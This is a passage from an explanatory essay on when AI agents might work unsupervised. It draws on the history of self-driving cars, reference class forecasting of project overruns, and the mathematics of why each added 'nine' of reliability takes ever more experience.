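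Most of the progress that did happen also didn't show up in the level numbers. In 2019, Waymo's trial in Phoenix was open to only 400 pre-approved people and, by Brooks's account, still had safety staff in the cars. By late 2026, anyone could hail one of its taxis in several large cities. Waymo was aiming for Level 4 throughout, and because manufacturers assign levels by what they intend a system to do, its level never had to change.

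### From demonstration to service

Self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations long before anyone could sell the technology. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck on the road in 1986. In 1987, at a conference in Santa Cruz that Brooks attended, the engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a car had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on the autobahn near Munich. Karpathy remembers taking a faultless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thinking that the technology was very close. The company didn't announce its first million driverless miles until 2023.

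A flawless ride is weak evidence that a car can drive safely on its own. In 2019, Uber's target was for its safety drivers to intervene no more than once every 13 miles, and according to Brooks it was nowhere near that. If a car just met the target and interventions came at random, about 46% of ten-mile rides (e^(−10/13)) would pass without one, even though the car would still need a safety driver.

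The same car would be too unreliable for a taxi service. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, and Hubbard puts the average trip that quarter at 4.25 miles. At one intervention every 13 miles, about 28% of those rides, or 100,000 a week, would need at least one. A demonstration can therefore show that a car is capable without showing that it is reliable enough for a service.

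### Causes of the delay

Rare situations were probably the largest cause of the delay in deployment. When a Tesla owner offered Brooks a ride to show how far the technology had come, Brooks replied that "average case performance does not include edge case performance", and that edge cases were delaying deployment. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, has similarly said that something a person might meet once in a lifetime of driving happens to a large fleet every week or month.

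In the June edition of *From the road* (2026), Waymo equated 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, which makes a lifetime at most about 880,000 miles. Waymo also says its cars drive over four million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet meets a typical once-in-a-lifetime situation four or five times a week, and has to handle it nearly every time. Karpathy calls the slow work of removing failures in such situations a "march of nines".

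Proving safety also took time, because serious crashes are rare even among human drivers. By the benchmark Waymo uses, they have about one serious-injury crash every five million miles. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough to tell the police about in its first million driverless miles, but that was far too little driving to show anything about serious injuries. The limited evidence may have slowed Waymo's expansion, but the company still carried passengers for years before the insurance institute's study appeared.

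Cost is harder to separate from reliability. In 2018, Waymo made deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but seven years later it was running only about 2,000 cars, so a shortage of vehicles didn't limit its growth. Karpathy argues that the early services weren't economical. Other companies lacked the money or patience to continue. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and General Motors ended the robotaxi business of its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024. Even a working service has costs that the levels don't capture, such as driving without passengers. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger aboard in the third quarter of 2026.

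Regulation explains little of the early delay. In 2015, Musk forecast that the cars would be ready in 2017 and allowed a year for regulators to approve them, but regulators had nothing to approve because the cars weren't ready. The rules matter more now that the technology works. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento, San Diego, and the rest of the Bay Area and Los Angeles only in August 2026. Federal regulators have also sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab, its purpose-built taxi, meets safety standards, according to 苏. All seven of Tesla's driverless cities are in Texas and Florida, which have fairly permissive rules but also very little snow, so the list alone doesn't show whether rules or weather mattered more.

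Self-driving cars seemed later than they were partly because people misdescribed what they were waiting for. The journalist Brooks quotes took Musk's million cars that needed no attention to be Level 5, meaning they could drive anywhere at any time. Taxis that cover part of a city, with remote staff on call, arrived a few years late, but a car that can replace its owner's driving everywhere still hasn't arrived. The forecast "self-driving cars by 2020" can therefore be wrong by a few years or by an unknown amount, depending on what the forecaster meant.

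An operating domain can also shrink while the autonomy level stays the same. Waymo stopped using freeways in the spring of 2026 and began gradually restoring access at the end of July, more than two months later, but its taxis remained Level 4 throughout.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The long delay in self-driving cars is a poor guide to how soon AI agents will manage reversible work. A car's mistake can kill someone within a second, but much of what an agent does can be redone. An agent that writes a faulty program can run the tests, find the fault and start again, and an agent that drafts a bad report wastes some of its user's reading time. If an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts, a test reliably catches the failures, and each attempt is independent, then the agent will succeed within three attempts more than 99% of the time.

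Agents also need no new vehicles, depots or sensors, whereas Waymo has to buy, equip, clean and charge every taxi it adds. A company with one reliable agent can run thousands of copies as soon as it can pay for the computing power. This could greatly shorten the time between the first reliable agent and widespread use, though it doesn't make the first one any easier to build.

Other work is more like driving. Agents that send payments, delete records or change live software can do damage that is hard or impossible to reverse. Karpathy argues that professional software, like driving, leaves little room for error, since a single mistake can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. A self-driving taxi that can't handle a situation can stop and call for help fairly safely, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state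 than if it had never started.

Agents may face an even wider range of situations than cars do. Roads have lanes, signs and a shared set of rules, and a car's task is always to reach a destination without hitting anything. A fully autonomous agent would have to handle jobs with different goals, tools and standards, as well as many rare cases within each job.

Brooks extended the comparison to human-level AI. He argued that such an AI should be able to drive, so driving must be the easier problem, and if driving needs another 30 to 50 years, human-level AI needs at least as long. The logic is sound for an AI that can do everything a person can, but it doesn't apply to an agent that only works at a computer. AI systems don't have to acquire skills in the order that people find easy, so such an agent can be excellent at accounting or programming without ever learning to drive.

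The best reply to pessimists is that driverless taxis did arrive, and spread quickly once they were reliable enough. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which means they doubled about every five months. Anyone who extrapolated from the slow decade before 2023 would have been badly wrong. Tesla's driverless mileage grew about fivefold between late July and the end of September 2026, though from a much smaller base.

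Growth at that rate isn't guaranteed to continue. Hubbard found that Waymo gave 3% fewer rides in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that even its record September was only about 8% above its weekly peak in April. The fast growth was also in restricted service, which hasn't yet produced a car that can go anywhere. For agents, the closest equivalent would be unsupervised work in a few well-understood jobs, with a person on call for the cases the agent can't handle. That could come years before full autonomy, and because software is easy to copy, it could spread through those jobs much faster than Waymo spread through American cities.

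## What do comparable projects suggest, and which ones are comparable?

Self-driving cars are only one case, and a forecaster can do better by collecting many. Reference class forecasting predicts a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar past projects. Governments use it to budget for roads and railways, with fairly good results. For AI agents, the forecast depends mostly on which past projects the forecaster counts as similar, and reasonable choices give forecasts ranging from a few years to several decades.

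### The planning fallacy

The method grew out of research on a bias that Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called the planning fallacy. In *Intuitive Prediction*, they observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take, even when they have missed many earlier deadlines. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) illustrate the fallacy with the Channel Tunnel, whose builders expected to spend £4.9 billion and run the first trains in June 1993. By the time they wrote the paper, the expected cost was at least £10 billion and the opening had slipped to May 1994.

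Kahneman and Tversky blamed what people now call the inside view, forecasting a project by thinking through its steps. Each possible setback looks unlikely, so the planner leaves it out. But if ten independent setbacks each have a 5% chance of delaying a building, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. A planner taking the outside view ignores the steps and looks at how long such projects usually take. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) add in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people tend to treat each problem as unique, and so neglect the statistics of the past.

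Kahneman had seen this happen on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, a story retold in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006). Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert, who knew this history but hadn't used it until asked, recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly worse than average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result.

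A forecaster who predicts a date from autonomy levels is also taking an inside view. They follow one technology through a list of expected steps that leaves out setbacks.

### How the method works

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure that planners could apply. The British government adopted it for large transport projects in the early 2000s.

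The planner first chooses a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. For British roads, the class contained 172 completed projects. The planner then looks at how far those projects went over budget. In this class, 40% went over by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. The planner treats the new road as typical of the class unless there is evidence that its estimators are better or worse than usual. Finally, the planner adjusts the budget to give the desired chance of staying within it. A road estimated at £100 million needs £132 million for an 80% chance, or £115 million for a 50% chance.

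The engineering firm Arup was an early user, reviewing the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. Using the figures for past rail projects, Arup calculated that the promoters needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

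Kahneman and Tversky's original version keeps more of the expert's own judgment. It pulls the expert's estimate towards the class average, and pulls harder when the outcome is difficult to predict:

adjusted forecast = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and ρ is 0.6. The adjusted forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If ρ were 0, the publisher should ignore the manuscript and forecast 4,000.

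### What past projects cost

Cost forecasts for transport projects have consistently been too low. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 projects worth $90 billion. Flyvbjerg reports that, after inflation, rail projects went over budget by 44.7% on average, bridges and tunnels by 33.8% and roads by 20.4%, and that cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If bad data had caused the errors, there should have been overestimates as well as underestimates, and the errors should have shrunk as the data improved. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, the 2002 paper, concludes that the best explanation is lying by promoters who want their projects approved. An AI company that is raising money also has a motive to announce early dates. Flyvbjerg warns that reference class forecasting does little good when the forecaster doesn't want to be accurate.

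Computing projects, which might seem closer to AI, show a different pattern. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a minority had very large overruns. In 495 cases, the cost was more than double the estimate. The worst was a small workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

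The overruns above a doubling follow a power law, which has far more extreme values than a bell curve. With the fitted exponent of 2.3, the chance that a project that has already doubled in cost will exceed x times its estimate is:

(x ÷ 2)^(−1.3)

By this formula, about 41% of the projects that double in cost will go on to quadruple, and 5% will cost more than 20 times the estimate. The paper suggests that this happens because software components rely on one another, so a fault in one can force changes in others, which force more changes in turn. Overruns are probably worse than these figures show, because the data leave out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to take part.

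In the IT data, a typical project may finish close to plan while the average result is far worse, so a single "most likely" date leaves out most of the risk, even if the forecaster adds some years to every estimate.

### Does the method improve forecasts?

The most encouraging test comes from Britain, which made the method mandatory in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large British transport projects approved after the change with an earlier government study of 50 public projects. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Planners were aiming for a 50% chance of finishing within budget, and 62% of the projects did so. In the United States, where officials used other methods and aimed for a 70% chance, only 53% of 68 projects finished within budget.

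This is good evidence about averages, but the earlier group wasn't limited to transport, and Park had to leave out cancelled projects. Individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The method had corrected the bias, but planners couldn't use it to predict which projects would go wrong.

Smaller tests give mixed results. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that the method forecast both cost and time better than two standard techniques. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam tested it on 52 real projects in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, where it improved time forecasts by an average of 4.3 percentage points and cost forecasts by 2.6. Matching projects on one property, such as industry or size, improved time forecasts by 2.2 points.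 Matching on five improved them by 6.9, and adding a sixth brought no further gain. A version that also allowed for the spread of past errors overcorrected and made forecasts worse than no adjustment. Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, followed a huge Danish public project and found no improvement in its cost estimates.

In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles and judged the evidence positive on the whole, with important exceptions. Some researchers they cite doubt that optimism is the main cause of overruns and blame complexity and honest error instead. Forecasts can also be too cautious. In one study of 57 hydropower dams, the method would have stopped some worthwhile projects as well as some bad ones, with no overall economic gain.

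All of this evidence concerns the cost, and sometimes the schedule, of projects with a fixed specification. Engineers already know how to build a road when they estimate its cost, but nobody has a finished design for a fully autonomous AI agent, so forecasters have to estimate when someone will find one that works. Kahneman and Tversky put such questions in a separate category. They called the date of an effective cure for leukemia "essentially unique" because there is little or no record of similar outcomes to consult. Flyvbjerg also concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies. Planners of fusion power plants have the same difficulty, since nobody has built one. Cantarelli and colleagues describe one proposal, which is to compare the plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Forecasters of AI agents can make similar comparisons, but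 these would support a forecast much less than Park's figures support a road budget.

### Candidate classes for AI agents

Besides cars, at least five groups of past cases have some claim to be comparable.

**Robots in open physical settings.** Companies adopted robots early where they could control the surroundings. General Motors installed an industrial robot arm in 1961, in a factory where each part came to the same spot. Mining companies have run driverless trucks since 2008, on roads closed to the public. Homes are much less predictable, and the most common household robot is still a vacuum cleaner. If agents resemble robots, they will work alone on the most predictable parts of a business for decades before anyone trusts them with the rest.

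**Medical imaging.** In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. In 2025 hospitals were still short of radiologists. Hinton said that year that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also choose which scans to take, compare them with a patient's history and talk to other doctors, so software that reads one kind of image well does only part of the job. But less than two years after Hinton's forecast, American regulators authorized a program to do one narrow task unsupervised. It screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage, with no specialist checking the image.

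**Speech recognition and machine translation.** In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating about 60 Russian sentences into English. One of the organizers thought the problem might be solved in important fields within three to five years. Anyone who extrapolated from the demonstration would have been wrong by decades. In 1966 a committee advising the American government saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon, and most of the funding disappeared. Speech recognition also progressed slowly after a 1952 machine that could recognize spoken digits. Neural networks then improved both within a few years, a change that a forecaster in 2010 would have missed by extrapolating from the previous half-century. People now read machine translations of menus and messages without anyone checking them, but courts still employ interpreters.

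**Aircraft.** In 1947 an American military transport plane crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including the take-off and landing. Airliners began landing automatically with passengers aboard in 1965. Long-haul flights once also carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, but automation shrank the crew, and by the 1980s new airliners needed only two pilots. That number has not fallen since. The pilots are there for rare emergencies, and airlines have little reason to remove them when their pay is a small part of the cost of a flight and one crash can kill hundreds. The aircraft record therefore partly reflects what has been permitted, as well as how long the engineering takes.

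In games and mathematics, machines often passed people sooner than expected. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best programs for the board game Go, guessed that beating a top player might take another ten years, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in two. In mathematics, AI reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2024 and the gold-medal standard a year later. Chess shows that a human supervisor can become a hindrance. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the programs improved until the person's corrections mostly made the play worse. Few jobs, however, offer the fixed rules, clear winner and millions of risk-free practice rounds that games do.

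### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster decides that by 2025 AI agents did impressive work but a person still had to check it, and wants to know how long it will be until nobody has to. The forecaster could defensibly compare agents to programs that compete in intellectual contests, since both work entirely on computers, or to autonomous vehicles, since both act in the world and their actions have consequences.

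| Case | Impressive, but not yet enough | Enough | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2024: silver-medal standard | 2025: gold-medal standard | 1 |
| Go | 2012: a program beats a leading professional with a four-stone head start | 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history | 4 |
| Chess | 1983: a program earns a master's rating | 1997: Deep Blue beats the world champion | 14 |
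| Metro trains | 1968: London's Victoria line runs automatically with an operator aboard | 1983: Lille opens a metro without drivers | 15 |
| Cars | 1987: a car drives itself on the autobahn | 2020: Waymo opens its driverless taxis to the general public | 33 |
| Airliners | 1947: a plane crosses the Atlantic automatically | Not yet | More than 79 |

The median for the contests is 4 years, which would put unsupervised agents in 2029. For the vehicles it is 33 years, which gives 2058. The unfinished airliner case is already the longest of the three, so its final length won't change the median.

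A forecaster who finds both classes partly relevant can weight them. If each case counts equally within its class, two of the three contests took less than ten years and none of the vehicles did. With a weight w on the contests, the chance of success within ten years is:

w × 2/3 + (1 − w) × 0

| Weight on contests | Weight on vehicles | Chance within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 67% | 4 years |
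| 80% | 20% | 53% | 4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 14 to 15 years |
| 20% | 80% | 13% | 33 years |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 33 years |

Two people who agree on every date in the list can therefore disagree by almost 30 years about when agents will work alone, if one thinks an agent is more like a chess program and the other more like a train.

Including the forecaster's own judgment doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a forecaster expects a wait of 5 years based on recent progress, and such predictions have a ρ of 0.3. With the medians standing in for the class averages, Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives about 4 years if the class is contests and about 25 if it is vehicles. The choice of class matters more when something is harder to predict, and the arrival of a new technology is very hard to predict.

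Both sets of figures probably make full autonomy look closer than it is, because every case in the table is a single job, while full autonomy covers many at once. The table also sets a generous standard for completion. Waymo's first driverless taxis covered part of one metropolitan area, and some school students still outscored the AI that reached gold standard. However, the figures may overestimate how long agents will take, because they count calendar years, and the engineers who automated the Victoria line had far less money, computing power and AI assistance than AI companies have now.

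### The reference class problem

Philosophers knew about this difficulty long before anyone applied it to AI. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of smokers, marathon runners and 60-year-olds. Each class has a different death rate, so it is unclear which one to use to estimate this person's chance of reaching 80.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates two versions of the question. The metaphysical version is what the person's probability really is. Hájek answers that probabilities are always relative to some condition, so the chance given smoking and the chance given marathon running can both be correct. The epistemological version is which of those probabilities someone should rely on when making a decision, and Hájek concedes that it remains unsolved. In the worked example, "67% if agents are like contests" and "0% if agents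 are like vehicles" don't contradict each other, but a company deciding how many supervisors to hire still has to pick a number.

Narrowing the class makes its members more like the case at hand, but each added condition leaves fewer of them. For the smoker, the narrower class would be 60-year-old smokers who run marathons. Servranckx and colleagues found that even with 52 ordinary projects, adding conditions stopped helping after five. The narrowest class for general AI agents contains only general AI agents, and none of them has reached full autonomy.

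Researchers have also tried giving more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one. Cantarelli and colleagues describe several such schemes, with weights set by experts or by measurements of cost, duration and scope. Measurements work for bridges, but nobody knows which similarities matter for AI agents. The weights would therefore come from the forecaster's own theory of why some technologies took so long, which makes the forecast an inside view again, though a more explicit one than usual.

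Small samples make the problem worse, because adding or removing one project can change the median. Removing the Mathematical Olympiad raises the median for the contests from 4 years to 9. Adding elevators to the vehicles would change that group's median too, by an amount that depends on which early elevator counts as the start.

The choice of cases is rarely neutral, either. A class built from memory will contain too many famous failures, such as Hinton's forecast and the missing million robotaxis, which people remember because they were public and embarrassing. Few remember the machines that read addresses on envelopes. In 1997 the US Postal Service had 55 centres where clerks typed in the addresses that its machines couldn't read, and by 2013 it needed only two. Nobody made a famous prediction about it, so it seldom appears on lists of AI's broken promises. A class built from official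 records can contain too few failures, because the records of both Park and the IT researchers leave out cancelled projects. In Kahneman's story, excluding cancelled projects would have removed 40% of the teams.

A forecaster can reduce these problems by choosing the cases before looking at how long they took, and by publishing the result for every class considered. It also helps to forecast one kind of work at a time. An agent that writes code against a thorough set of tests has a lot in common with a chess program, since it can try again after a failure and check whether it has succeeded. An agent that runs a hospital's purchasing has more in common with an airliner. Contests and vehicles then serve as rough guides to different jobs, rather than as rival forecasts of a single date. Full autonomy includes both kinds of work, so it can't arrive before the slower one is automated.

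The outside view helps counter overconfidence even when the right reference class is in doubt. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the answer, the answer typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time. In the worked example, giving the two classes equal weight leaves a one-in-three chance of a wait of four years or less, and the same chance of a wait of 33 years or more. Someone who is sure that agents will work alone by 2030, or that they won't before 2050, needs evidence about agents themselves strong enough to rule out four of the six cases in the table.

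## Why does each further gain in reliability take so long?

Engineers find and fix the common failures first. The remaining failures are rarer, so each one takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. If a system could handle only situations it had already encountered, each additional nine of reliability (such as going from 99% to 99.9%) would take many times more experience than the one before. AI agents can often handle new situations, so how long their later nines take depends on how well they generalize and how many failures one improvement can remove.

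### Karpathy's nines

Andrej Karpathy gave the best-known version of this argument, a milder one, in October 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "every single nine is a constant amount of work". By his account, a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and reaching 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99% will each take as much work as reaching 90% did.

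If Karpathy is right, reaching 90% reliability takes a quarter of the work needed to reach 99.99%. Reaching 99% takes half of that work, although a system at 99% is only one percentage point short of perfect reliability.

Karpathy was describing how much work each gain in reliability takes, not how long it takes. He recalled that Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.99% would take between five and seven and a half years. A much larger team, or one with AI doing most of the engineering, could do the same work sooner. Karpathy also said he wasn't sure of the Tesla number, which he was roughly recalling from memory.

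Karpathy soon changed his mind about how good agents were. In the interview he said that they "just don't work" as substitutes for employees, and that fixing this would take about a decade. In February 2026 he said that coding agents had barely worked before December but had since become reliable, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. The Decoder also reported that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. He joined Anthropic later, in May 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026).

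None of this contradicts the claim about nines. Karpathy still thought agents needed human direction and oversight, and an agent that fails one time in ten can be very useful to a programmer who reviews its work. But agents went from barely useful to very useful in about two months, much faster than his estimate of a decade suggested, which is a reason to be cautious about using nines to forecast dates.

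### Why rare failures cost more

Suppose an AI meets some situations much more often than others. The most common makes up 61% of cases, the second 15% and the third 7%, with the frequency of the i-th most common proportional to 1/i². The AI fails in each situation until engineers fix that failure, and they fix the most common failures first.

| Success rate | Situations fixed | How often the last of them comes up |
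|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | Once in 59 cases |
| 99% | 61 | Once in about 6,100 cases |
| 99.9% | 608 | Once in about 608,000 cases |
| 99.99% | 6,079 | Once in about 61 million cases |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as many fixes as the one before, and engineers have to watch about a hundred times as many cases to find the situations that need fixing.

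The general version replaces 1/i² with i^(−a), where a is any number above 1. A smaller a means a heavier tail, with more of the cases in rare situations. After n trials, the AI has probably met every situation that comes up more often than about once in n trials. Since i^(−a) equals 1/n when i = n^(1/a), these are roughly the n^(1/a) commonest situations. The frequencies of all the situations beyond some rank r add up to about r^(1−a) ÷ (a − 1). Putting in r = n^(1/a) gives:

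share of cases still unseen ≈ constant × n^(−(1 − 1/a))

| a | Unseen share falls as | Experience needed for one more nine | For three more nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times as much | 32,000 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times | 1 billion times |

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derived this result for a program that memorizes the right answer to everything it has seen and fails on anything new. He tested the formula on the text of a book in which more than half of the different words appeared only once. It fitted reasonably well at first, but the error eventually fell faster than predicted because a book contains a limited number of different words.

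In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) derives the same formula from a general model of experience. He concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and only secondarily on how the learner works. If so, better engineering may lower an agent's failure rate without reducing the effort each further nine of reliability takes relative to the one before.

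Novikov's model also allows for forgetting. Suppose that each time a situation comes up, the system learns to handle it with probability w if it couldn't before, and loses the ability with probability u if it could. Its success rate then levels off at w ÷ (w + u). If learning is 99 times as likely as forgetting, more experience won't get the system past 99%. Engineers therefore need to keep new fixes from undoing old ones, and this matters more with each added nine of reliability.

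### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer can't list the situations that an agent has yet to meet, but can estimate how often they will come up. Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*. Statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

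If a tester runs 1,000 tasks and 30 kinds of situation turn up exactly once, the chance that the next task brings a new kind is about 3%. Any of the 1,000 tasks could have come last, and the last task would have been new only if no other task was of the same kind. That is true of 30 of the 1,000 tasks.

The method works best when the distribution has a heavy tail. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator of the unseen share can keep its error small relative to that share for every possible pattern of frequencies. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that have occurred too rarely for a developer to trust the system in them.

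The best data for AI agents come from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 4,961 real sessions of people using coding agents. An AI judge found failures in 738 sessions and described the main one in each by what would have prevented it. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions into 538 kinds of failure, with fewer than 1.4 failures per kind on average.

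They simulated testing by drawing sessions at random from this set. At first, the chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure was about 15%. After 3,000 sessions it was below 10%, and the numbers of failures and of kinds of failure imply that it was about 6%. If developers had permanently fixed each kind of failure the first time it appeared, this testing would have raised the success rate from about 85% to about 94%, a gain of less than half a nine.

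The simulation contained only those 538 kinds of failure, but the data also allow a rough estimate of how often other kinds would occur. For 738 failures to fall into 538 kinds, at least 338 kinds must have occurred only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, at least 6.8% of further sessions (338 ÷ 4,961) would fail in a new way, so an agent with all 538 kinds fixed would succeed at most about 93% of the time.

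These numbers depend on what counts as one kind of failure. When Li and colleagues had an AI group the failures, it produced 451 kinds, and the same arithmetic gives a minimum of 3.3%. Either way, fixing coding agents' failures one at a time looks like a slow way to gain even one nine.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Engineers encountered this problem earlier with self-driving cars. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, named it in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). At the time, the simplest plan for making a car safe was to drive it until it failed, fix the failure and drive it again. Koopman warned that this might never be enough if the world contained too many different surprises.

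In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The sample would probably contain no grand prize, so anyone relying on it would miss the most important outcome. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile and important.

Many rare situations are new combinations of familiar things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a self-driving car should stop and then go once the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A car trained on thousands of examples of people, poles and stop signs may still fail to distinguish these two situations. A hundred familiar features can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so engineers can't expect to collect examples of them all.

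Koopman adds that finding a failure doesn't guarantee a fix. He cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from examples, so engineers have no separate part to repair.

Koopman thinks that cars able to handle enough rare situations by themselves are "easily a decade away", if they are possible at all, but he gives no calculation for the decade. The evidence that driving has a heavy tail is also mostly qualitative, and nobody can work out the value of a for driving without counts of how often each situation occurs. Waymo's injury record, which is much better than that of human drivers, shows that a company doesn't have to automate every rare situation to run a safe service. It can restrict the operating domain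 and leave many of the remaining cases to remote staff. Koopman accepts this and argues that companies should treat those staff as essential to safety. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect continued human help than to expect unsafe cars.

### Failures that nobody has to meet first

The derivation assumes that a system fails in every situation it hasn't encountered before. Hutter and Novikov acknowledge that their models leave out generalization, the ability to apply what has been learned to something new. Hutter calls generalization central to nearly all interesting machine learning.

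*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that not every rare situation is hard, even if it never came up during development. A car that has learned to avoid obstacles will probably avoid a sofa on the motorway, even if it has never seen one there. Patel put this objection to Karpathy, saying that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Karpathy agreed that these models generalize better but doubted that the ability came "completely out of the box".

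Generalization changes the formula in a simple way:

failure rate from new situations = share of cases still unseen × chance of failing in an unseen case

If an agent handles 90% of new situations correctly, its failure rate from them is a tenth of what the memorizing model predicts, which adds one nine of reliability. But if that 90% never improves, the next nine will still take 100 times as much experience when a = 2. To reach later nines with less than a 100-fold increase, the agent has to keep getting better at handling new situations.

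One improvement can also remove many rare failures at once. *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles* (2022) describes an experimental driving planner that succeeded in 98.09% of cases. After the researchers made it account for the uncertainty in its predictions, it became more cautious in situations with little training data, and its success rate rose to 99.65%. The change cut failures by a factor of more than five, or about three-quarters of a nine, but made driving somewhat less efficient.

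Agents' failures have common causes too. *DeployBench* (2026) tested agents on installing and running research software. The 181 failed runs shared five recurring causes, such as incompatible software packages and badly configured graphics processors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents that always noticed and used such evidence might have avoided up to 63% of the failures, which would be a big improvement but less than the 90% needed to add a full nine of reliability.

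In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for optimism. They accept that no finite set of fixes can cover every possible task, but argue that within a bounded job, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction, most errors fall into a few recurring kinds. They cite a catalogue that sorts the errors of 83 models into 17 categories, and a study of programming problems in which two error types made up 86% of failures.

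Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. One of those two error types, AssertionError, usually means only that the program gave a wrong answer. Wrong answers have countless causes, so a few error types may still need many different fixes. Their better evidence is that one tool can fix several kinds of error. An agent that can run code, for example, makes fewer mistakes in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates. Even so, by their own rough formula, finding five more kinds of error takes about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many.

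Arbuzov and colleagues' short list and Li and colleagues' 538 kinds of failure conflict less than they seem to. The short lists use broad labels, while Li and colleagues tried to separate failures that needed different remedies, across many users and projects. Their count is closer to the number of separate repairs an engineer would have to make. It doesn't show how many of those failures switching to a better model would eliminate.

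### Rising, constant or falling cost

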